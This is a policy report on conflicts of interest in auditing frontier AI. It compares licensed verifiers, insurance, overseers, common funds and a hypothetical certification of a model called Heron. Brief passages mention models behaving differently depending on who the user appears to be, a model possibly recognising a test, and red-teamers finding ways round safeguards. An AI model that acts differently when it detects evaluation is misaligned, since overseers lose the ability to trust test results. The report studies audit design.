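Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) think licences can overcome this pressure. The idea owes much to Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets*. The government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way to meet them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs and takes no money from corporations, argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write detailed rules. Private verifiers can update their methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unreliable.

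The threat of revocation is the best part of this argument, because an IVO that loses its licence loses all its clients, whereas an ordinary certifier that refuses a certificate may lose one.

Competition is a less convincing safeguard. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, expects verifiers to build track records, since no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but a developer hoping for an easy audit would also like a fast, cheap verifier. The market rewards strictness only if customers or the government demand it.

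The threat of losing the licence therefore has to be the main deterrent to lenient audits. Suppose a lenient report would keep a client worth $5 million to the verifier, while losing the licence would cost it $50 million. The verifier would expect to profit from leniency if the chance of losing the licence were below 10%. If the government revokes licences only after a disaster, the chance will be much lower, because disasters are rare. The government would need to find bad audits before they led to harm.

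The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that this defeats the purpose of IVOs. The government would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If it had both, he says, it would have much less reason to outsource verification.

He overstates this a little, since checking a sample of audits, as in Gujarat, takes far fewer people than doing all of them. But those people would still need to be as skilled as the auditors they check.

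California's SB 813 became law in September 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues, although Weil had described it in July as having failed. The law lets organisations apply for state designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs) but does not require any developer to use one.

### Insurers with money at stake

Weil, who is also a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would rather give the verifier's job to insurers. The law would require each frontier developer to carry liability insurance. Unlike a paid auditor, an insurer that misjudged the risk would have to pay for the harm, so it would have a reason to judge accurately.

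The insurer could assess the developer directly or hire an outside evaluator. It could charge more for a model that was hard to examine, and make cover conditional on fixing a fault. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a fresh assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. It could do both without knowing whether a particular model is safe.

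Supporters of IVOs often point to UL (Underwriters Laboratories), an American certifier that manufacturers pay to test their products. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He thinks having manufacturers pay works today because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want strict tests. A rogue AI model, however, might attack a company that had never bought anything from its developer.

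Insurers may also have more reason to invest in safety than their clients do. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood therefore benefits much more than the owner does. An insurer covering several AI developers might pay for safety research for the same reason.

But insurers compete for clients too. A low premium wins business immediately, and claims may not come until years later, after the person who set the price has left. Insurers may also have ties to the AI industry. AIUC, a startup that both certifies and insures AI agents, raised $15 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann, and its chief executive had previously worked at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

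### Could insurers price a catastrophe?

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, but frontier AI has few such records. Cyber insurance had the same difficulty. Most organisations kept attacks secret, according to the Institute for Law and AI, so early policies mainly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Attackers also kept changing their methods, which made past losses less useful for predicting future ones.

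Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. An insurer needs a price at which it is willing to offer cover, and it can set that price high when the evidence is thin. He notes that Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. Other insurers have tried to limit their exposure even to ordinary AI mistakes, which are far smaller than a catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

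Having money at stake may also not be enough to make insurers good inspectors. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed ways to verify their clients' security well enough to make those clients safer.

For the largest disasters, even a perfectly informed insurer would have the wrong incentive. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a model causes $1 trillion in damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $10 billion:

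| | Whole of society | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Yearly value of halving the risk | $500 million | $5 million |

The insurer would refuse to pay $20 million a year for a precaution worth $500 million to everyone else. Even a premium that priced the policy correctly could reflect only 1% of the danger.

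Weil accepts this point. He writes that insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor when the risks are this extreme. He would therefore make them disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as US law does with nuclear reactor operators.

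He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of agents, reduce the risk of catastrophe as well. This seems right for a stolen model or an escaped agent, but it is less clear for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because there may be no smaller accidents that lead to claims and alert the insurer.

Catastrophe bonds could make more money available. A developer would make regular payments to investors, who would lose their investment if a defined disaster occurred. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that a separate legal entity would hold the investors' money, so the funds would be available when needed. The bonds would cover losses only up to the amount invested.

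Insurers would need good evaluators in any case. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), they currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and independent verification would have to supply one. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

### An overseer of auditors

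Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, the regulator of American auditors created after the Enron scandal. The nonprofit would set auditing standards, inspect audits and revoke the credentials of auditors who did poor work. The government would approve its standards, but the nonprofit could pay higher salaries than a government agency, which would help it hire people able to check frontier AI audits.

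They also want an accreditation programme, with a basic qualification for auditors and further ones in subjects such as biosecurity. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, says accreditation should be built first. He says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, admits that clients' payments will always make auditors look less impartial, and wants accreditors to oversee auditors and enforce the rules.

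An overseer can test auditors as well as read their files. Forensic laboratories test their staff's skills with simulated cases, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such cases into AI evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which are real. An overseer could plant a fault in a model and see which auditors reported it. This should expose carelessness that doesn't show in the files, although an overseer couldn't simulate an entire company for an auditor to inspect.

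This approach has shown its limits in the United States, where audited companies still choose and pay their auditors. Two decades after Enron, PCAOB inspectors were still finding many audits based on too little evidence, and the government has since replaced most of the PCAOB's board.

An overseer for AI could face the same political pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint its board, with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Such a board would protect the overseer better, but the United States might not let foreign governments help supervise the auditors of its most valuable companies.

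### A common fund that assigns the work

Developers could instead pay into a fund that chooses and pays the auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimates this at $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay for their financial audits. A nonprofit would run the fund and rotate the assessors. The plan also calls for other checks, such as requiring a second person to approve important work (the four-eyes principle).

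Their fund would start with voluntary contributions, so a company that disliked its assessor could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about removed posts, has a similar weakness. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board depends on Meta to add more.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes payment into the fund compulsory. The fund's administrator would select the IVO for each assessment, and neither developers nor IVOs would help govern the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating assessments, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Two of the paper's four authors work at Humane Intelligence, which sells AI evaluation services and could gain from such a law.

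This proposal has the best evidence, because the Gujarat experiment also used a central fund and random assignment. But the researchers made other changes at the same time, so the fund alone might achieve much less.

The administrator would also become a target for lobbying. A developer that could no longer choose a lenient auditor might try to persuade the administrator that a strict one was unqualified. With so few auditors in the field, removing even two or three from the list could determine who got the job.

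### Public bodies as auditors

A government agency could do the audits itself without depending on clients for income. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, whereas METR has between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20.

An industry can fund its auditor even when the auditor is a public body. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. The companies run the clinical trials but do not choose who reviews the results.

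Public bodies have other conflicts of interest. A government may want its own country's developers to beat foreign competitors, or may use their models in its armed forces. It may also struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Without a legal right to test models, an agency needs developers' permission, just as METR does.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have meanwhile set rules for themselves. In December 2025, METR, SecureBio, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Brundage and colleagues, Kalkar and colleagues and SecureBio describe these conditions:

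- The evaluator's pay may not depend on the results.
- The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- Anyone who owns shares directly in the developer, or whose immediate family does, should take no part in evaluating it.
- The evaluator chooses the methods and the criteria for success.
- The report states the limits on the evaluator's access and on what it may publish.

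SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It sometimes accepts a developer's money to cover its costs and sometimes declines it, and it discloses which in its public reports. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot have unfavourable results removed.

AEF-1 therefore still lets developers choose and pay their evaluators. It guards against hidden ties and payment for a good result, but an evaluator could meet every condition above and still soften a report in the hope of more work. SecureBio's account mentions no rule requiring someone outside the team to approve the conclusion.

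Outsiders may struggle to check whether an evaluator follows the AEF-1 standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied it to real projects but had to rely on public documents to judge independence, because the contracts were secret.

### Experts with shares and former colleagues

Auditing organisations hire from the same small pool of experts whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide assess frontier AI safety full-time at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Many experts in the field own shares in AI companies, often because they used to work for one. King expects former engineers from those companies to help staff the new IVOs.

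Someone with $2 million of shares in a developer would lose $200,000 if a critical report cut the company's value by 10%. Former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly, since many AI companies are not publicly traded.

Owning shares in a competitor could make an evaluator too harsh. The AEF-1 rule, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, covers only shares in the company under evaluation, so certifiers should ask about shares in competitors too.

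Brundage and colleagues would ban direct shareholdings only for lead auditors, while everyone else would disclose theirs. A recent employee of the developer could work on one narrow technical task under someone else's direction. These rules would let audit teams keep people who know how a developer trains its models, but the lead auditor could sign work that a shareholder had mostly done.

An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year may also not want to embarrass it now. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction. But a long wait could discourage talented people from becoming auditors, because developers are among the best employers in their field.

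Disclosure does less to address shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Miranda Bogen and others that evaluators and developers often belong to the same social circles and think alike about which risks matter. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, former OpenAI employees created AVERI, the institute behind Brundage and colleagues' proposal. They may know better than most where to look for faults, but they may also overlook the same things as their former colleagues.

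Training more people would help with most of these problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academic researchers, who often have the technical skills but would need to learn to audit. Until more people are trained, requiring a separate decision-maker makes the shortage worse, because every certificate needs a second expert without such ties.

### Which conflicts would remain?

| Arrangement | What it improves | What it leaves |
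|---|---|---|
| Separate decision-maker | Evaluators no longer judge their own work | The certifier wants to keep its client |
| Licensed IVOs | Lenient verifiers risk losing all their business | Developers can still shop for a lenient verifier |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer pays for misjudging insured harms | Little reason to prevent losses above the policy limit |
| Overseer of auditors | Poor audits are easier to discover and punish | Developers still choose and pay |
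| Compulsory common fund | Developers no longer choose or directly pay | Lobbying of the administrator |
| Public auditor | No need to win clients | Political pressure and national interests |

The most promising combination is a compulsory fund that assigns auditors and an overseer that repeats some of their work, because together they would include most of the measures tested in the Gujarat experiment. Insurers could use the same audits to price coverage for ordinary harms. All of this would require legislation, and the auditors would still need a legal right to access the developer's models and records.

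Developers could adopt a weaker version immediately. A developer could let an outside body choose its auditor from a list of qualified candidates, then sign a non-renewable three-year contract that it could not cancel over an unfavourable finding. The auditor could not win a renewal by pleasing that developer, though it might still want to impress other developers.

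## How would a separate certification decision work for a frontier model?

The decision could go to another person in the same certification body, to another organisation or to a public authority. Private laboratories already test the security of IT products such as firewalls and operating systems, and a national authority reviews their work before the product gets its certificate. Nobody does this for frontier models yet. The hardest problem would be finding a pass mark that experts accept.

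### Three degrees of separation

ISO/IEC 17065 requires only the smallest degree of separation, that someone other than the evaluator makes the certification decision. This separation matters more now that some evaluators have desks in developers' offices. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calling that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A colleague who had never worked in the developer's offices would be less likely to have grown close to its staff, but the colleague and the evaluator would still share an employer that wants to keep the client.

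If a separate organisation issues the certificate, the evaluators' employer cannot offer the developer an easy one. The decision-maker also does not share a manager with the evaluators. But a private certifier needs clients too. atsec's *Common Criteria* describes a private certifier in Sweden that the national accreditation body has accredited to ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying IT security. Under that accreditation, evaluators cannot take part in certification decisions, but the laboratory and the certifier may belong to the same company.

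A public authority doesn't need to win clients, and a law could give it the power to demand evidence. It may still have national interests in the result.

### How Common Criteria divides the work

In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes the security certification of IT products under Common Criteria from the perspective of a former evaluator at an American laboratory.

The vendor first writes a Security Target, which lists its claims about the product and defines which parts the certificate will cover. In the United States, these claims must match a Protection Profile, a set of requirements that a government programme publishes for a category of products. The vendor then chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. The laboratory sets up the product following the vendor's instructions, runs the prescribed tests, searches for known weaknesses and records evidence for every verdict. It sends its technical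 report to the national scheme, whose staff review the work. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificates.

The certifiers do raise objections. Patel quotes the revision history of one Security Target, in which the vendor expanded the part of the product under evaluation to address the certifier's comments. The rules for network devices also limit the laboratory's discretion. If the laboratory cannot complete a prescribed test successfully, the whole product normally fails, and the laboratory may change or skip a test only if the certification body agrees.

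Even so, certified products have had serious flaws. *sec-certs* (2023), an automated analysis of tens of thousands of certification documents, lists several that let attackers recover private keys from products certified at high assurance levels. One of these flaws, ROCA, affected chips certified as resistant to highly skilled attackers. The laboratories had not found the flaw, so the reviewers had no report of it to judge.

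Such cases show that an outside authority is not enough when the evaluation is too shallow, although we can't tell from them how many faults the reviewers caught. Patel points out that the standard cannot prescribe how to find an unknown flaw, so how thoroughly evaluators search depends partly on their skill and remaining time. The vendor's choice of laboratory can therefore affect how thorough the search is, no matter who grants the certificate.

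### Requirements and plan for an imaginary model

Suppose a developer wants a certificate for Heron, a model that customers will use in a chat window and as a coding agent. The certificate would state that Heron's safeguards stop it from giving customers serious help with cyberattacks. Heron, its certification scheme and all the numbers are imaginary. Some of the steps are already used elsewhere, and others are proposals.

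The scheme owner sets two requirements before anyone tests Heron:

- Evaluators send 1,000 harmful requests, drawn at random from a private collection. Heron may give serious help with no more than four.
- Human attackers spend three weeks looking for a way round the safeguards. If they find a method that works more than half the time, Heron fails.

The limit of four allows for chance. If Heron really helped with 1% of such requests, it would have only about a 3% chance of passing.

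Common Criteria already uses requirements written in advance for a whole category of products, but a pass mark set by an outside body for a frontier model's safeguards would be new.

The decision-maker must be able to see the dated requirements and a list of everything the certificate leaves out. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products refer to one another, warns that vendors might exclude functions central to the product. Heron's developer, for example, could leave out the coding agent, where the danger of cyberattacks is probably greatest. The scheme should let the decision-maker refuse a certificate whose scope would mislead customers.

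Next, the evaluators write their plan before they receive the model. This is called preregistration, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends it. The network represents nine countries and the European Union. Under its definition, evaluators document, review and approve their experiments, and draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model.

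Heron's decision-maker needs the dated evaluation plan and a dated record of every later change, with the reason for it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when they discover something important, so the scheme cannot simply forbid changes. The record helps the decision-maker tell whether the evaluators dropped a test because it was faulty or because Heron was failing it. However, the decision-maker should not write or approve the plan, since ISO/IEC 17065 treats planning as part of the evaluation.

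### Which Heron, and which results?

The evaluators then record exactly what they are testing. The International Network already advises evaluators to note the model's version, the company running it, the settings and whether the safeguards are on. The same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. For Heron, the record should also include a digital fingerprint of the parameters, the version of each filter, the standing instructions and the tools available to the coding agent.

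It should also state what Heron could infer about its users. In August 2026 the research nonprofit Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports that answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Heron's evaluators should therefore run some tests through ordinary customer accounts. The decision-maker must be able to compare the whole record with the version the developer plans to sell.

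During testing, the evaluators keep the full logs, not just the scores. Under the network's guidance, they should label each run as debugging, development or final, and record the settings they tried and discarded. The decision-maker needs a list of every run, including failed ones, and must be able to open any of them.

Hiding failed runs can change the reported result even if nobody invents a number. Suppose Heron actually helps with 1% of harmful requests, and the evaluators run the test ten times with fresh requests, blaming a technical fault each time Heron fails. The chance of at least one pass rises from about 3% with a single run to about 25% with ten. If the evaluators report only a passing run, the decision-maker receives a genuine result and has no way to know about the other nine.

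Refusals can also be hard to interpret. In Patel's example, a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, and the recording shows that the connection closed but not why. Heron might refuse a request because its safeguards worked, because it misunderstood the question or because it recognised a test. The decision-maker therefore needs the filter logs and any reasoning Heron wrote down, as well as the number of refusals.

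A developer may not want such a complete record to exist. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that a company that documents its system's limitations gives competitors, regulators and people suing it a guide to its weaknesses. A competitor that writes down less avoids this disadvantage. If every certified developer had to keep the same log, at least none of them could gain an advantage by recording less. The certifier could also keep the logs confidential, although a court might order it to hand them over.

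### Review, more tests and a decision

Heron gives serious help with three of the 1,000 requests, which is within the limit. The human attackers find a method that gets round the safeguards in two of five attempts. Since that is less than half, the evaluators recommend a certificate.

The decision-maker, who is also doing the review, thinks five attempts are too few and orders 50 more. The evaluators run them, and the method works 31 times, so Heron fails. The developer adds a filter. The evaluators repeat the attack and the 1,000-request test, with new requests, on the changed version, and Heron passes.

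A decision-maker who could only accept or refuse the original file might well have accepted it. ISO/IEC 17065 already requires the decision-maker to consider all the information from the evaluation, and Common Criteria reviewers send work back to laboratories. An explicit right to order more tests of a frontier model would be a new contract term. The developer would have to keep the model available, and the evaluators would have to reserve time. The evaluators should still run the tests, because the two roles would merge again if the decision-maker ran them.

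The decision-maker must also be able to question the evaluators directly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. In Heron's case, the most useful question might be why the evaluators stopped after five attempts, and the reason may not be documented.

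Finally, the decision-maker writes down the decision and its reasons. ISO/IEC 17065 requires reasons for a refusal, and Heron's scheme would require them for an approval too. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft, and its comments would stay in the file. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes that remain.

Common Criteria schemes publish the Security Target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's full technical report. Patel says buyers rarely open the public documents, so they may not notice how narrow a certificate is. Heron's certificate should therefore state on its first page which version it covers, which products it leaves out, and whether the decision-maker disagreed with the evaluators.

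### When Heron changes

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor fixes a security flaw, customers must choose between the certified version, which still has the flaw, and a safer version that is not yet certified. A certificate can be extended to minor updates, but attackers exploit flaws faster than the extension procedures can be completed.

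Heron's scheme should let the developer fix a flaw immediately and get a decision afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to specify which changes require a new evaluation, but say there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger one. The following rules are one possible answer, which no scheme has adopted:

| Change | Status of the certificate | What the decision-maker must see |
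|---|---|---|
| An urgent filter against a new attack | Valid for 14 more days while a decision is pending | The filter, the reason for it and a short retest |
| A new tool for the coding agent | Does not cover the tool until a new decision | Tests of the agent using the tool |
| Further training | Does not cover the retrained model | A new evaluation, with the old results for comparison |
| Customers get round the safeguards | Decision on suspension within two days | The incident report and the evaluators' attempt to repeat it |
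| The developer asks for a narrower scope | Unchanged until a new decision | The reason for the request and any recent incidents |

The last rule responds to a practice that *Chain of trust* observed in Common Criteria. After a vulnerability was found, some vendors narrowed the certification's scope instead of fixing the product and recertifying it. If customers found that Heron's coding agent could attack networks, its developer might ask for a certificate that covered only the chat window. The decision-maker could agree, but should publish the reason.

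Even if the developer changes nothing, a certificate can also become misleading. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that people use AI systems in unexpected ways and that some harms appear only in use. Heron's decision-maker should therefore see incident reports for as long as the certificate is valid.

### Are there enough people, and is there enough time?

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. If the decision-maker also needed a team of that size, separating the certification decision from the evaluation would be impractical.

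But judging a file takes fewer people than producing it. Suppose six developers each submit four models a year, and a panel of three experts spends two weeks on each model. That comes to 144 person-weeks, or about three full-time jobs. One panel could serve several certifiers, as long as none of its members worked for a developer.

Those few people would need to understand the tests very well, since a decision-maker who cannot follow them will tend to agree with the evaluators. IT security has a competence standard, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 19896-3:2023* (2023), which certification authorities can use to recruit, assess and authorise reviewers. Frontier AI would need a similar standard.

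Finding time for a separate review is harder. Common Criteria evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel, while a frontier developer may allow only days. Much of the delay comes from choices the vendor makes before the evaluation begins, such as claiming features the product lacks. This suggests the separate review is not the main cause, although Patel worked at one laboratory and does not measure how common each problem is.

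Some European governments offer a faster security certification with a fixed time limit. The *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement* covers these schemes, and its members are government bodies that act as certifiers. The limit makes the decision date predictable, but evaluators have to leave out any work that doesn't fit within it.

Heron's decision-maker could save time by reading the requirements, plan and logs as soon as the evaluators produce them. The final decision might then take two or three days. This would not help if the developer finished training on Monday and wanted to release on Friday, because the human attackers alone need three weeks.

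### Secret material

Adding a separate decision-maker exposes the developer's secrets to at least one more person. For Heron, these could include attack methods that work and details of its training.

Common Criteria laboratories already send their unpublished technical reports to the national scheme, so disclosure to a second organisation is normal in that field. Heron's decision-maker could read the most sensitive parts at the developer's offices. The added risk seems small if only two or three people need access in addition to the evaluation team. A public authority might need more people, but it may also have secure premises and staff with security clearance.

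If the developer refuses to show the decision-maker something, the scheme should treat any requirement that depends on it as unproven. The decision-maker could also tell the public whether a redacted passage affected the conclusion. That would partly answer Edwards, who told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

### What if there is no agreed pass mark?

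The strongest objection to certifying frontier models now is that there are no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing them, according to Brundage and colleagues. Nobody has shown that Heron's limit of four in 1,000 would be safe. If a model helped with four in 1,000 requests, an attacker who sent 100 different ones would have about a 33% chance of getting help at least once.

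A separate decision-maker cannot solve this problem, and might make an arbitrary number look more official. Certifiers could start by certifying narrower claims, such as that Heron blocked a given share of requests under stated conditions. Common Criteria works partly this way, since the laboratory tests a product only against the claims in its Security Target. Buyers would learn whether the developer's claims were true, but would have to judge for themselves whether the model was safe enough.

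The scheme owner could also test whether a requirement is clear enough to support certificates by giving the same files to two panels. Brundage and colleagues suggest using agreement between auditors as a measure of audit quality. If the panels often disagreed about Heron, the requirement would be too vague. The evaluators could then publish a reasoned opinion, but nobody should issue a certificate. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both panels could share a mistaken view of what is dangerous.

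### Who answers for a wrong certificate?

Separating the certification decision from the evaluation can make it unclear who is responsible. Illinois avoids this by having the lead auditor sign the report. Brundage and colleagues also want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, and cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves results. They warn that accountability can be diluted when several organisations work together.

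However, a lead auditor's signature does not mean that someone new has reviewed the evidence. Brundage and colleagues mention a lead auditor who signs while a subcontractor does all the real work, and a decision-maker could just as easily sign whatever the evaluators recommend.

Heron's scheme could require the lead evaluator and the decision-maker to sign different statements. The lead evaluator would confirm that the file was accurate and included every run, and the decision-maker would confirm that the evidence in the file met the requirements. The lead evaluator would then be responsible if nine failed runs turned out to be missing, while the decision-maker would be responsible if the log listed those runs and he or she ignored them. Two partners already sign audits of Chinese companies, but both vouch for the same report.

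The remaining duties also need to be assigned. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use a table that assigns responsibility for each stage of building and running an AI system. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, neither of which is a frontier model. A certifier could draw up a similar table for the audit, naming who checks the model's fingerprint, who approves changes to the plan and who reads incident reports.

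Some failures would still not be clearly anyone's fault. If attackers bypassed Heron's safeguards with a method nobody had thought to include in the requirements, both signed statements could be true. The certification body would remain responsible for the certificate, because under ISO/IEC 17065 it cannot pass that responsibility to either signatory.
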